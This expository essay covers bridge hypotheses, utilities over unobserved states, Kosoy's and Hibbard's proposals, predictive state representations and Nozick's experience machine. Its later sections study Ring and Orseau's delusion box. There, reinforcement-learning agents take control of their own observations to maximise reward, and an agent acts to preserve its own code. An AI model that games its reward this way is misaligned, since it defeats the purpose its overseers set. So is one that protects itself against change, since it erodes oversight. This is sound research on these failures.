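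A commenter on *Can We Do Without Bridge Hypotheses?* replies that prediction doesn't require a bridge, since AIXI ignores models of the world and works only with perceptions. This removes bridge hypotheses as a separate category, but the program still needs most of the bits used to specify them. If the shortest program for Cai's colours simulates a grid, it must also contain the step that turns tiles into colours. Another commenter suggests starting from an innate model of reality that already contains the bridging rules, and mapping every hypothesis onto it. The designer then assumes a bridge instead of leaving the agent to learn one.

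The other reply comes from updateless decision theory, which Wei Dai and others raised in discussion of Bensinger's essays. An updateless agent chooses a policy, a complete plan of which action to take on each input, instead of revising its beliefs as data come in. It chooses by considering what would happen in each possible universe if its decision procedure produced the actions in that policy. Dai argues that this involves only a general uncertainty about which physical systems carry out which computations. The same uncertainty arises when we ask whether a computer is searching for a counterexample to a theorem, so experience needs no special rules.

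Bensinger calls this the only candidate he knows for doing without bridges, but says he doesn't understand it well enough to judge. It removes the comparison between colours and tiles. But to work out the consequences of a policy, the agent must know which parts of a universe carry out its decision procedure, and on which inputs. Identifying these takes the place of the bridge, and the agent needs a method for doing it.

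### The bridge transform

Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel published such a method in late 2021. Their paper, *Infra-Bayesian physicalism*, starts with the problem that bridges make hypotheses longer. The laws of physics don't single out any observer, so a hypothesis that predicts a robot's camera images needs the laws plus a rule that finds the camera and translates its state into pixels. Kosoy and Appel expect this rule to take more bits than the laws themselves. An agent that weights hypotheses by total length would then find it about as plausible, before observing anything, that it is a random clump of dust as that it is a robot.

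Such an agent also gives too much importance to events that are simple in its own terms. "All pixels turn black" is a short description, although the corresponding arrangement of atoms is complicated. A hypothesis that the laws of physics change when the pixels turn black is therefore only slightly longer than one in which they stay the same. Kosoy and Appel object that throwing a towel over the camera shouldn't make an agent doubt physics.

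A defender of Solomonoff induction can answer that a thousand extra bits lead the agent to make only a limited number of mistakes. Kosoy and Appel reply that practical learning methods may need far more data than this limit suggests. For example, an agent that must guess an n-digit password gets no reward until it guesses correctly, so its learning time grows exponentially with n. They add that a rare mistake can do great harm.

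Their alternative describes the world by its physical state and a list of the outputs of all the programs in some set. The agent is unsure about the outputs because it hasn't run all the programs. A hypothesis is a joint belief about the physical state and the outputs. The bridge transform determines which programs the physical world is running. Roughly, it lets the outputs vary in every way that leaves the facts contained in the physical state unchanged. A program counts as running if its output can't vary, because the physical world then contains that output.

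Take a program P that outputs 0 or 1, and a lamp. Under one hypothesis, the lamp is on exactly when P outputs 1. The output can't change while the lamp stays the same, so this world runs P. Under another hypothesis, the lamp is off whatever P outputs, so this world doesn't run P.

The agent's own source code is one of the programs, with histories of actions and observations as its inputs. The agent can therefore locate itself by working out which histories the world runs its code on, without a separate rule for translating atoms into pixels. This requires a kind of uncertainty that ordinary probabilities don't express. If a hypothesis assigned definite probabilities to the outputs, the transform would count nearly every program as always running. An infra-Bayesian hypothesis instead contains a set of probability distributions, without assigning probabilities to them.

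The construction assumes that the agent has a computer and access to its own source code, and Kosoy and Appel work mostly with finite sets. They have not proved that their agent learns faster than one with bridge rules. The transform also relies on the hypothesis to specify how the lamp depends on P. If P outputs 0, the lamp is off under both hypotheses, so the agent can't tell from the lamp whether the world runs P and still needs a prior to choose between the hypotheses.

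### Shadows on the walls of a cube

In 1938 the philosopher Hans Reichenbach used a thought experiment to explore the link between experience and the world. He imagined people imprisoned in a huge cube with walls of translucent white cloth. Birds fly outside, and the sun casts their shadows on the ceiling. A friendly ghost has set up mirrors that cast a second shadow of each bird on one of the walls. The inhabitants can't get near the cloth, but they notice that whenever a shadow on the ceiling flaps its wings, a shadow on the wall does too.

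Reichenbach held that they would come to infer a common cause outside the cube. *On Reichenbach's argument for scientific realism* (2011) divides his reasoning into two parts. The first aims to show that it may be reasonable to believe in things nobody can observe. The second extends this to the whole external world, considered as separate from our sensations.

Elliott Sober, also writing in 2011, is sympathetic to Reichenbach but finds two different arguments in his work. One uses the law of likelihood, by which evidence favours whichever hypothesis makes it more probable. Suppose each shadow flaps in about half of all seconds, and the two match for 20 seconds in a row. The chance of this would be 2⁻²⁰, about one in a million, if the shadows had independent causes, but they would be certain to match if a single bird cast both.

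But a law by which the shadow on the ceiling directly controls the one on the wall makes the match certain too. The likelihoods are then equal, so the choice between the bird and the law depends on prior probabilities, which the other argument relies on. Reichenbach preferred the bird because, inside the cube, matching shadows had always come with a third body that cast them. This is weak support, since a mirror can also project the image on one screen onto another. It also gives no support for the external world as a whole, because nobody has stepped outside experience to check such a case.

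Simplicity gives the same result as the likelihoods. The shadow on the ceiling and the shadow on the wall each take two numbers to locate, and one of these numbers is the same for both. If each number takes 10 bits and the flight is too irregular to compress, describing 100 moments takes 4,000 bits when the shadows are separate and 3,000 when one bird casts both. Simplicity therefore favors the bird by about 1,000 bits. But a law that copies the shared number from ceiling to wall also needs only 3,000 bits, plus a short rule. It might even be shorter than the bird hypothesis, since it leaves out the sun and the mirrors.

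Sober tries to strengthen the argument with interventions. A person at the beach sees waves break and hears them crash. With closed eyes the person still hears them, and with blocked ears still sees them, so neither experience causes the other, and they presumably have a common cause. The inhabitants of the cube could try something similar by shining a bright lamp at the ceiling until the shadow there disappears. If the shadow on the wall keeps moving, a copying law needs a hidden state, much like the bird, to represent the shadow that is no longer there.

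This shows that the common cause is hidden, but not that it lies outside the mind. Sober considers whether the intention to go to the beach could be the common cause, and answers that sights and sounds are more closely correlated than the intention would explain. He challenges the solipsist, who believes that only their own mind exists, to find a better candidate. The solipsist can propose that the first beach-like experience causes the later sights and sounds. Correlated events also don't always have a common cause. Bread prices in Britain and sea levels in Venice both rose for centuries without one.

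*Experimental Evidence for the Existence of an External World* looks for something the solipsist's mind can't do. In one experiment, the author is unreliable at judging which four-digit numbers are prime, while an apparent spreadsheet gets them right. In another, the author forgets strings of digits and letters that an apparent collaborator has in hidden notes. In the third, the author keeps losing at chess. According to the paper, the most straightforward interpretation is that something exists which is better at these tasks than the author's own mind. A solipsist could instead credit an unconscious part of the mind, so the inference again relies on a preference for simple explanations.

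### From simpler to true

In 2009, the philosopher Michael Huemer made a purely arithmetical argument for giving simple hypotheses more probability. For any phenomenon there is a simplest theory but no most complex one. The probabilities must add up to one, so they have to shrink eventually as complexity grows, but they may shrink very slowly. Suppose there is one hypothesis at each level of complexity, the simplest has probability 0.01, and each of the others is 1% less probable than the one before. Then the simplest hypothesis is 99% likely to be false, and a hypothesis ten levels up is only about 10% less probable than the simplest. In Solomonoff's scheme, by contrast, ten extra bits make a hypothesis 1,024 times less probable.

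The pump example tests the stronger preference. The perfect-sensor model needs one number, the 0.6 chance that the pump runs. The unresponsive-sensor model needs two numbers and the noisy-sensor model needs three. If each number takes five bits and these are the only candidates, the agent assigns probabilities of 96.9% to the perfect sensor, 3.0% to the unresponsive one and 0.1% to the noisy one. Anyone who has worked with sensors would consider the noisy one most likely. If the sensor is unresponsive, the agent sends no mechanic after a reading of 1 and loses an average of 20 each time, and nothing it observes will correct this.

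Norton argues in *The material theory of induction* that facts about the subject, rather than a universal rule, make an inductive inference good or bad. On this view, the noisy sensor is more probable because people have checked many similar sensors against the truth and found errors. Simplicity is a good guide where the background facts favour simple hypotheses, but it may mislead elsewhere. An agent with only its readings has no such facts, so on Norton's account it has no reason to prefer any of the three models.

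Simple theories have often predicted well in science, which is some evidence for preferring them. Most of that record concerns theories that made different predictions, so people could test which was right. The record bears on equivalent hypotheses only when a new instrument later separates them, as a second, accurate sensor would separate the models of the pump. If the simpler hypothesis proved correct in a high share of those cases, that would be evidence for trusting simplicity before the next instrument arrives. But to apply that result to states that no instrument will ever reveal, the agent has to assume that they resemble the states that instruments did reveal, and it can't test that assumption.

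## Defining a utility function over states that are never observed

An agent that has settled on a model, by simplicity or otherwise, still needs an objective. A utility over histories, U(h), assigns a number to each sequence of actions and observations, and the agent can always calculate it from its own record. A utility over states, u(s), assigns a number to each state of the world, so an agent that never observes the state can't evaluate it directly.

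A model m turns a utility over states into a utility over histories. The agent averages u over the states that might be the true one, given its history:

U(h) = Σₛ P(s | h, m) × u(s)

Suppose the agent assigns a utility of 1 to a running pump and 0 to a stopped one. With the noisy sensor, a history that ends in a reading of 1 has a utility of 0.75, and one that ends in a reading of 0 has a utility of 0.125. The sensor reads 1 on 60% of days, so the average utility is 0.6 × 0.75 + 0.4 × 0.125 = 0.5, which is the chance that the pump is running. For any model that stays fixed, U(h) and u(s) have the same expected value under every plan, so they rank all plans in the same order.

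But U(h), unlike u(s), depends on the model. A history that ends in a 1 has a utility of 1 with the perfect sensor and 0.5 with the unresponsive one. If an engineer had built the figures 0.75 and 0.125 into an agent as its goal, the agent would keep using them even after learning that its sensor was perfect, whereas an agent with a utility function over states would recalculate the utility of each history.

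Every utility over histories can also be written as a utility over states, using the degenerate model that treats the whole history as the hidden state. But those states contain only the agent's own record, so a preference about them isn't yet a preference about something outside that record, such as a pump.

### A decision that no observation can settle

The two float′ worlds give every sequence of observations the same probability, whatever the agent does. Suppose the agent gets a utility of 1 if its action takes the world to state 2, the middle position, and that it never perceives this utility. It has just reset, so the world is in state 1. It can take float′ at a cost of 0.51, or do nothing at no cost. The chance of reaching the middle is 0.5 in the first world and about 0.526 in the second, so the expected gain from float′ is

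First world: 0.5 − 0.51 = −0.01

Second world: 0.526 − 0.51 = 0.016

The agent should therefore do nothing in the first world and take float′ in the second. If it takes float′ and then senses, it gets a 0 with probability 0.6 in both worlds. After a 0, the probability that the world is in the middle position is 0.5 ÷ 0.6 = 0.833 in the first world and 0.526 ÷ 0.6 = 0.877 in the second, so the same history has a different utility in each world.

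After any history, the middle position is 1/0.95 times as probable in the second world as in the first. Multiplying every utility by the same positive number doesn't change the order of the options, so an agent that cared only about the middle position would act identically in both worlds. The two models lead to different acts only when the agent weighs the middle position against something that has the same value in both worlds, as energy does in this example.

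The stakes are tiny here but larger in other equivalent worlds. In the version that rules out the jump from state 1 to state 3, float′ reaches the middle with probability 0.6, so the best action differs between the models for any utility penalty between 0.5 and 0.6. An agent that values state 3 would give up as much as 0.1 utility to take float′ in the first world, but none in this one.

An agent that is uncertain which model is right can average over them. If it gives the first world probability w and the second 1 − w, it should give up the 0.51 when w is below about 0.62. No record can change w, so the agent's prior determines the decision.

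### Finding the valued variable in a learned model

If the agent has yet to learn its model, its designer can't write u(s) as a list of numbers, because there is no list of states to attach them to. Hibbard (2012), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, proposes giving the agent a description instead. The agent learns the single most probable model, searches it for a variable that fits the description, and uses that model to calculate U(h) by the averaging formula. The description could consist of text, images or recordings, for example of a person called John Smith whose health the agent should protect.

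Hibbard wanted to prevent agents from deluding themselves. In 2011, Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau described a delusion box, a device that lets an agent alter its own observations. They argued that an agent whose reward is one of its observations will use the box once it is confident enough that the box exists, because the box can give it the highest reward at every step. Hibbard contrasts this with his concern for his dogs. He can't see them, so he uses his mental model of them to judge that they are reasonably happy. This gives him a reason to avoid anything that would make the model inaccurate.

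His worked example is a world with three hidden Boolean variables, s, r and v. At every step, r takes the previous value of s, and v takes the previous value of r. The new s is true if exactly one of the previous r and v was true, except that with probability 0.01 it takes the opposite value. The agent normally sees s and v, but it can switch on a delusion box that shows it any two values it chooses. At each step it also guesses the value of r, which it doesn't observe. Its utility is 1 if the guess is correct and 0 otherwise.

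The agent first spends a training period looking for the shortest program that fits its record. For long stretches, the two bits it sees run through a cycle of seven steps. Two bits have only four combinations, too few to track the position in such a cycle. The cycle also usually continues correctly while the box is on, so the memory of the position can't be in the agent's sensors. Hibbard argues that the agent will very probably infer the true rules, which include a third bit that it never sees. The description in its utility function then fits only r.

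The agent can now work out how the box would affect its guesses of r. The present value of r is the previous value of s. If the box was off at the previous step, the agent saw that value and its guess is certain to be right. If the box was on, the agent has to calculate the value from earlier observations, and it is right 99% of the time. This accuracy falls toward 50% the longer the box stays on, so the agent leaves the box off. By contrast, an agent rewarded whenever it saw "true" in the place of s would keep the box on permanently, because s is true only half the time in the long run.

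This protection depends on the noise. Hibbard points out that in a deterministic world, an agent that has learned an accurate model can predict every later state without making further observations, so it loses nothing by using the box. He argues from examples and doesn't prove the result for a broad class of agents.

A more general weakness is that the description has to fit exactly one variable. Hibbard accepts that it may fit none or several, and that a designer who knows nothing about an agent's world can't give the agent a utility function of this kind. He adds that ordinary rewards don't avoid the problem, since a designer has to know a lot about a world to be sure that its reward signal matches what the agent should be doing.

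Even a unique fit can be wrong. Consider a model in which the third bit stores the opposite of r, and the rules for s and v reverse it again. This model predicts the same observations as the correct one whatever the agent does, and its third bit is also the only one the agent doesn't see. An agent with this model would guess wrong at every step while expecting a utility of 1. The agent avoids this mistake in Hibbard's example because the reversed model needs extra negations, which make it longer. In a real circuit, though, a high voltage might stand for either value, so the shorter program may not match the wiring.

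Hibbard's method therefore works only if the observations and the agent's prior together determine the described variable, including which of its values is which, and its probability after each history. In the float′ worlds, the description "the position between the other two" picks out state 2 each time, but the probability of being there is still either 0.5 or 0.526.

### Rewards that an experiment can estimate

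People often care about results they won't see. *Reinforcement learning with imperceptible rewards* (Kosoy, 2019) gives the example of Alice, who lives in Dominica and donates money to save someone in Africa from malaria. Kosoy asks which rewards of this kind an agent can learn to pursue.

An agent can't learn to pursue every utility function over states it never observes. In Kosoy's first example, one of two actions always leads to a good state, worth 1, and the other to a bad state, worth 0. The agent doesn't know which is which and can't find out, because every state gives the same observation. If both possibilities are equally likely, the expected reward is 0.5 after any history. When each reward counts 90% as much as the one before, the agent expects a total of 5 whatever it does. An agent that knew the right action from the start would expect 9.5, because the starting state is worth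 0.5 and every later one would be worth 1.

The difference of 4.5 is the agent's regret, the standard measure of how much an agent loses by having to learn. Replacing the hidden reward with its expected value given the history would make the regret appear to be zero, because the new reward is 0.5 at every step even for an agent that knows the right action. The translation from states to histories therefore preserves expected utility but not regret.

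Kosoy's solution attaches rewards only to differences that can show up in observations. An instrumental state is the set of probabilities for future observations under every course of action. The good and bad states lead to the same probabilities for future observations, so they are one instrumental state and must have the same reward.

An instrumental reward function also has to respect mixtures. If a state behaves exactly like a lottery between two others, its reward must be the corresponding average of theirs. Otherwise the reward would again depend on something that no observation could reveal. (Kosoy also requires the reward to be continuous, so that differences in the very distant future make little difference to it.)

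The rule about mixtures removes the disagreement between the float′ worlds. State 2 of the second world behaves like a mixture of 95% state 2 and 5% state 3 of the first. If those states are worth 1 and 0, the mixture must be worth 0.95 and not 1. The expected reward from float′ in the second world is then 0.526 × 0.95 = 0.5, as in the first world, and the agent shouldn't give up a reward of 0.51 for it in either.

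Kosoy proves that for every instrumental reward function there is an experiment that estimates it. The experiment is a way of acting that is certain to end, together with a score for each possible result, and the expected score equals the reward of the state in which the experiment began. In the float′ worlds, the agent can sense, take float′ and sense again. The score is 2 if the second reading is a 1, minus 0.8 if the first reading was a 1. For the first world, the expected scores are

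State 1: 2 × 0.4 − 0.8 = 0

State 2: 2 × 0.5 = 1

State 3: 2 × 0 = 0

For state 2 of the second world, the expected score is 2 × 0.475 = 0.95, the value that the rule about mixtures requires.

An experiment of this kind doesn't have to identify the state the world was in. In Moore's four-state machine, no experiment is guaranteed to show that the machine started in state A. But suppose the experimenter tosses a coin, enters 0 after heads and 1 after tails, and looks at the next output. An output of 1 scores 2 after heads and −2 after tails, and an output of 0 scores 0. The expected score is 1 from state A and 0 from each of the other three. It can therefore be legitimate to reward starting in A, although a single run never confirms that the machine did.

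The experiment can also destroy what the agent values. Kosoy imagines a machine that wants paperclips and controls a workshop inside a box by pulling levers. Sounds from the box only hint at what is happening inside. Opening a shutter would show the machine a snapshot of the metal, but would also make the tools move chaotically and ruin the metal's shape. The machine can learn to make paperclips by looking occasionally, but to keep any, it must leave the shutter closed most of the time and value things it can't see.

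Kosoy shows that learning can succeed for a simpler kind of agent, one that sees a label for every state but doesn't know what the label implies. For example, a robot that has to sort gold and silver balls by weight can see their colours but must experiment to find out which metal is heavier. If no mistake is irreversible and the experiments have a limited expected length, some policy's average regret per step falls to zero as the agent gives more weight to the distant future. Kosoy leaves the case of truly hidden states to later work.

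Instrumental rewards are defined by the probabilities of observations, so they don't require anything about the hidden states to be identifiable. This also limits what they can be about. For example, an agent in the Tiger problem might want the tiger to be on the left. If its hearing is 85% accurate, the probability of this is (x − 0.15) ÷ 0.7, where x is the probability that it next hears a growl from the left. As an instrumental reward, this formula is about growls, so an agent whose hearing swaps left and right would be satisfied by a tiger on the right and would not be mistaken by its own standard.

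Kosoy discusses another limit, the agent's own death. If an agent receives one fixed signal forever after it dies, every possible state of the world after its death is the same instrumental state and has the same reward. A bodyguard robot then has no reason to step in front of a bullet, since its reward can't depend on whether the person it protects survives. Kosoy considers letting the reward differ between unobservable states after death, which would allow the sacrifice, but the agent would no longer be guaranteed to learn. Another option is an outside adviser who knows which irreversible acts are worthwhile, but Kosoy leaves it to later research to prove that this would work.

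### Which rewards a set of predictions can express

A predictive state representation (PSR) has no hidden states for a designer to attach rewards to. Baisero and Amato (2021) ask in *Reconciling Rewards with Predictive State Representations* when a PSR can still reproduce the rewards of a POMDP.

Let r be the list of rewards for one action, with one number per hidden state. If the agent's belief state is b, its expected reward is b · r. Now let C be a table with a row for each hidden state and a column for each core test, containing the probability of that test from that state. The PSR's predictions are the averages of these rows, weighted by belief, so p = b × C. A linear reward in the PSR gives each prediction a fixed weight and adds up the results. If w is the list of weights, the PSR's reward is p · w = b × C × w. This equals b · r for every possible belief state exactly when

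C × w = r

The rewards must therefore be a weighted sum of the columns of C. If C has as many independent columns as there are hidden states, such weights exist for any rewards. Otherwise, some rewards have no counterpart in the PSR.

In the Tiger problem, C has the rows (0.85, 0.15) and (0.15, 0.85). A reward of 1 for a tiger on the left and 0 for a tiger on the right needs weights of about 1.214 and −0.214 on the probabilities of a left and a right growl. These weights are also the scores for an experiment that listens once. A finite POMDP's rewards meet Baisero and Amato's condition exactly when they are instrumental in Kosoy's sense, since both definitions make the reward depend linearly on the probabilities of tests. If the problem includes a "not yet placed" state, its row is (0.5, 0.5), so its reward has to be the average of the other two, and no weights can give a reward of 1 for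 "not yet placed" and 0 for both sides.

Baisero and Amato say the condition is necessary whenever every hidden state is reachable, which is slightly too strong. With the unresponsive pump sensor, both states are reachable and both rows of C are the same, so a reward for running fails the condition. But the agent's belief stays at one half, so a PSR with a constant reward of 0.5 gives the correct expected reward after every history. The condition is necessary only if the agent's beliefs vary enough over its possible histories to reveal every difference between the two sides.

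A failure of the condition can have serious effects, as in the load/unload problem. An agent moves along a corridor of five cells and gets a reward of 1 for picking up a load at one end when it is empty, and for dropping the load at the other end. It sees whether it is at the loading end, the unloading end or in between, but not whether it is carrying anything. There are ten hidden states, two for each cell, and the load has no effect on any future observation. The PSR therefore has only five core tests and merges the loaded and empty states in each cell.

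The closest linear approximation gives a reward of 0.5 for being at either end, loaded or not. The best plan under the true rewards is to go back and forth, but under the approximation it is to reach one end and stay there. Over 1,000 episodes of 100 steps, the policy computed from the PSR had an average true return of 0.6, compared with 4.5 for the policy computed from the POMDP and 1.2 for acting at random. The PSR policy looked excellent under the PSR's approximate rewards, with an average return of 9.1.

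The agent could have kept track of its load from its history, which shows which end it visited last, even though its forecasts did not contain this information. Kosoy allows for such cases with semi-instrumental rewards, which depend on both the history and the instrumental state. An agent can estimate these rewards only while it remembers its history. Kosoy finds them less suitable as a model of goal-directed behaviour because, for any behaviour, one can construct a semi-instrumental reward that makes it optimal.

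The problem also occurs outside the contrived corridor example. Baisero and Amato checked 63 small POMDPs, most of them from a standard collection, and found that eight failed the condition, all with large errors. They could compute long-run policies for six of the eight. The policy from the PSR was worse than the true optimum in five of those, and in the sixth every policy did equally well.

They also propose a remedy, the reward-predictive state representation, which is built from expected rewards as well as probabilities. One of these quantities might be the expected reward for loading after two moves to the left. The representation never needs more of these quantities than there are hidden states, and in all six problems its policies matched the POMDP's. An agent could learn such a model without ever seeing a hidden state if somebody supplied the rewards during training, even if they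 were absent later. If nobody can ever see the reward, its expected value after each history has to come from a POMDP that the designer already trusts.

Similarly, even when an ordinary PSR meets the condition, the designer must know C to choose the reward weights, and the observations don't determine C. The float′ worlds share one PSR, but rewarding the middle position requires different weights in each. Both worlds have three hidden states and three independent tests, so some set of weights can express this reward in either world. In the first world, the weights are 2 on the chance of a 1 from float′ followed by sensing, and −0.8 on the chance of a 1 from sensing now. In the second, they are about 2.105 and −0.842.

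### Rewards for signals and rewards for places

Shaw and colleagues compared the two kinds of reward in their hallway experiments. To send their agent to the middle of the hallway, they attached the reward either to signals typical of the middle or to the state in the learned model that corresponds to the middle.

The experiments used two hallways with the same movements but different signals in the middle. In the directional hallway, each move from the middle tends to give the signal for the end it heads towards. Rewarding those two action-signal pairs worked well in both a PSR and a learned POMDP. Rewarding the state did worse when data were scarce, because the agent's estimates of the transition probabilities improved slowly.

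In the noisy hallway, the signals in the middle are ambiguous. An agent that is certain it is in the middle expects the same mixture of signals as an agent that has no idea where it is. Rewards attached to the signals therefore give both situations the same value, so the planner rated staying in the middle and resetting equally and wasted actions on resets. In the other approach, Shaw and colleagues rewarded the state with the least predictable signals, measured by entropy summed over all actions. Once the agent had learned the transition probabilities well enough, it went to the middle and stayed there.

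These results count against rewards for single signals, but not against all utilities over histories. Shaw and colleagues' method can fully recover both hallways, so the states' forecasts must be linearly independent. Baisero and Amato's condition then implies that some weighted sum of predictions about longer sequences exactly equals the reward for the middle. A designer would have trouble guessing the weights, but could calculate them from the recovered table of states.

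The reward for the least predictable state is also an example of Hibbard's method, but it identifies the state by a description instead of a name, so it works however the agent has numbered its states. It requires the agent to have separated the middle from the other states and learned the middle's signals correctly. It also assumes that the middle has the least predictable signals.

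## Whether an unobserved world can ground preferences

An agent with a model can act on rewards for states it never observes. But a utility function over histories could lead to the same choices, so one may doubt that the agent really has a preference about the world. Philosophers usually approach the question by imagining someone who has all the right experiences without the events that normally cause them.

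### The experience machine

In 1974 Robert Nozick described a machine that gives people any experiences they want. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* quotes his 1989 version, in which people plug in for life. A user could have the experience of writing a great poem or of being loved, and would forget having plugged in. Everyone else can use a machine too, so nobody has to stay outside to help others. In a survey by the philosopher Dan Weijers, 84% of participants turned down the 1974 version, and 71% did so in a later survey that used a shorter description.

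The argument from the machine has two premises and a conclusion:

1. People who cared only about their experiences would plug in, because the machine's experiences are better.
2. Most people would refuse, even if they accepted everything Nozick says about the machine.
3. So most people care about something besides their experiences.

Philosophers have mainly used this argument against hedonism, the view that only pleasure and pain determine how good a life is for the person living it. To refute hedonism, they have to infer what is valuable from what people value, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that one doesn't follow from the other. They can at best argue that people value reality because it is valuable. Showing that preferences can be about an unobserved world doesn't require any conclusion about what is valuable, and a minority of people with such preferences would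 be enough.

Several objections lose their force once the question is about preferences. Some of Weijers's participants refused because they had responsibilities to others, and a philosopher in another survey answered, "I cannot ignore my husband and son". Critics discount such answers because the reasons are moral and ignore Nozick's stipulation that nobody needs help. But someone who wants their son to be well, whatever they experience, has a preference about the world. Another critic, Silverstein, argued that people refuse because the desire for pleasure shapes all their other desires. Even if that explains how people came to want contact with reality, they still have a preference for it.

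### Status quo bias

A more serious objection is that people may refuse because they dislike change. Felipe De Brigard tested this in 2010 by asking students whether they would leave if they learned that they had always lived in a machine. Weijers instead asked about a stranger called Boris, who had spent half his life in a machine and half in reality. The table compares their results with those in Rowland's *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine* (2017).

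| Choice | Chose the machine | Chose reality |
|---|---|---|
| Plug into Nozick's machine (Weijers) | 16% | 84% |
| Stay in the machine, or leave for a maximum-security prison (De Brigard) | 87% | 13% |
| Stay in the machine, or leave for a millionaire's life in Monaco (De Brigard) | 50% | 50% |
| Boris, who has enjoyed the machine far more than reality (Weijers) | 54.5% | 45.5% |
| Boris, who will be equally happy either way (Rowland) | 10% | 90% |

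If people refused Nozick's machine only because they valued reality, most of De Brigard's participants should have chosen to leave the machine for a real life in Monaco. De Brigard concluded that people prefer whatever life they already have, and *Reality Doesn't Matter* (De Brigard 2025) adds risk aversion as another influence. *Experience machine experiments* reports another possible explanation from Basil Smith, that people may reasonably want to keep their existing relationships. Rowland adds that De Brigard's question doesn't remove status quo bias, because it makes the machine the status quo.

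Weijers's question about Boris avoids this problem but introduces another. Nearly all of Boris's best experiences took place in the machine, so a participant who valued reality could still choose the machine for him. For example, if contact with reality has a value of 10 and the machine's extra enjoyment has a value of 20, the machine is the better choice. Rowland therefore told 81 participants that Boris would be equally happy either way and wouldn't remember choosing, and 73 of them chose reality. Of the eight who chose the machine, seven had ticked the wrong box by accident or thought that the machine would be safer or more pleasant.

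The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that Rowland's participants couldn't answer that the two lives were equally good. Rowland had anticipated this objection and required participants to explain their choice. Only one of the 73 who chose reality said it made no difference. Indifferent people should also have divided about evenly between the two boxes. If all 81 participants had ticked at random, the chance of 73 or more choosing reality would have been less than one in a trillion.

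But people who are nearly indifferent needn't choose at random, because those who suspect that reality might matter slightly have a reason to choose it when they lose nothing by doing so. The survey therefore doesn't show how much people would give up for reality. It also described the two lives only as equally happy, whereas the philosophers Roger Crisp and Eden Lin compare lives in which every experience is the same. Still, most of Rowland's participants explained their choice by saying that reality matters in itself, which is evidence that people at least think they have preferences of this kind.

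Weijers also looked for people who had misunderstood the original story. He judged that 34% of those who refused had ignored part of it, for example by worrying that the machine would break down, and that 10% had imagined extra dangers. If these groups didn't overlap and we discard all their answers, about three quarters of the remaining participants still refused.

### The delusion box

The delusion box, which Hibbard's agent left switched off, is a mathematical counterpart of the experience machine. Ring and Orseau's *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* places the box between the world and the agent's sensors. When the world produces an observation e, the agent receives d(e), where d is a program that the agent chooses as part of its action. At the start, d leaves every observation unchanged.

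Ring and Orseau consider four agents, all with utilities over histories:

| Agent | Source of utility | Use of the box |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement-learning | A reward signal among its observations | Sets the signal to its maximum |
| Goal-seeking | Observations that count as reaching a goal | Produces those observations |
| Prediction-seeking | Correct predictions of its next observation | Makes its observations predictable |
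| Knowledge-seeking | Ruling out hypotheses about its environment | Avoids constant use |

For the reinforcement-learning agent, let P be its probability that the box exists and r its average reward per step without the box, on a scale from 0 to 1. Using the box is worth at least P per step. Leaving it alone is worth at most P × r + (1 − P), even if the agent would get the maximum reward in a world without a box. The agent therefore uses the box once

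P > 1 ÷ (2 − r)

For an average reward of 0.5, the threshold is 2/3. The goal-seeking agent may need much less confidence, because its utility halves with each step of delay. If it needs ten actions to reach its goal in the world but only three observations to make the goal seem reached, it uses the box once P exceeds 2³⁻¹⁰ = 1/128.

The knowledge-seeking agent is an exception because it learns nothing about the world from observations that it wrote itself. So an agent can have a utility over histories and still need its observations to come from the world. Controlling observations is as good as changing the world only if the agent's utility depends on which observations it gets and not on how it gets them.

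A utility over histories could also penalise use of the box, since a history includes the agent's actions. Similarly, a person who refuses the experience machine may be comparing whole histories, one of which includes the decision to plug in. Both thought experiments therefore count against utilities that depend only on later experiences, but not against other utilities over histories.

However, designers can write such a penalty only if they know which actions program the box. Ring and Orseau's learning agent doesn't know this in advance. To avoid the box however it is described, the agent needs a model of what produces its observations, which Hibbard's model-based utility supplies.

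An agent that cares only about its observations may also protect the world as a means to an end. Ring and Orseau consider agents whose code the environment can overwrite. They argue that, under simplified conditions, the best reinforcement-learning agent sets its reward to the maximum and then behaves exactly like an agent whose only goal is to preserve its code. It may avoid dangers and keep its surroundings safe without valuing those surroundings. Outsiders therefore can't always infer from an agent's careful behaviour that it has preferences about the world.

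### The charge of idleness

Someone may accept that people report preferences about an unobserved world but argue that these preferences do nothing. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a related worry, which Nozick asked his readers to set aside. If nobody can know what is real, then reality is of no use as a value for comparing lives. We can state the charge as an argument with three premises:

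1. No observation could show whether A or B is the case.
2. If no observation could show this, a preference for A over B can't affect any choice.
3. A preference that can't affect any choice has no content.
4. So a preference for A over B has no content.

The second premise is false. In the float′ worlds, the agent's preference for the middle position affected its choice although no observation could distinguish the two models. Agents with opposite preferences can also choose differently. Suppose a lever outside the sealed room controls the pump. The agent thinks there is a 0.8 chance that the pump runs with the lever up and stops with it down, and a 0.2 chance of the reverse. The sensor is unresponsive and nobody will ever enter the room. If the agent assigns a utility of 1 to a running pump and 0 to a stopped one, the expected utility is 0.8 with the lever up and 0.2 with it down, so the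 agent would give up as much as 0.6 utility to have the lever up. An agent with the same beliefs that wanted the pump stopped would give up as much to have it down. The two agents would therefore make opposite choices even though their observations of the pump would never differ.

The premise does hold for some preferences. If the agent considered both wirings equally likely, each lever position would have an expected utility of 0.5, and the agent's preference for a running pump wouldn't affect where it put the lever. A preference about the wiring itself also doesn't affect the choice. Suppose the agent gets extra utility k if "up" is the position that runs the pump. This adds 0.8k to the expected utility of every action, because no action changes the wiring, so the ranking of the actions stays the same.

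A preference doesn't affect an agent's choice if all the available actions lead to the same expected amount of what the agent prefers. Whether they do depends on the agent's prior and its options. The agent needs probabilities to choose, whatever their source, and observations matter only because they can change those probabilities.

The objection that the choice is arbitrary, because no experience can correct the 0.8, applies to the agent's belief, not its preference. If the agent knew that 80% of levers from this manufacturer run the pump when they are up, its belief would be better founded, but it would still want the same thing.

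The critic can also say that the agent likes having the lever up and would give up 0.6 for it. This description predicts the same choice without mentioning the pump, so an instrumentalist might prefer it. If the agent found a wiring diagram, the two descriptions would predict different choices, since an agent that cared about the pump might move the lever. But if no evidence about the wiring is possible, the agent's choices alone can't determine which description is right.

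### What choices reveal

Economists often treat choices as the main or only evidence of what people prefer, an approach called revealed preference. The trouble is that a choice depends on probabilities and utilities together. An outsider who learns that the agent would pay up to 0.6 to have the lever up can explain this in several ways:

| Chance that "up" runs the pump | Utility of running minus utility of stopped | Most it would pay for "up" |
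|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1 | (0.8 − 0.2) × 1 = 0.6 |
| 0.9 | 0.75 | (0.9 − 0.1) × 0.75 = 0.6 |
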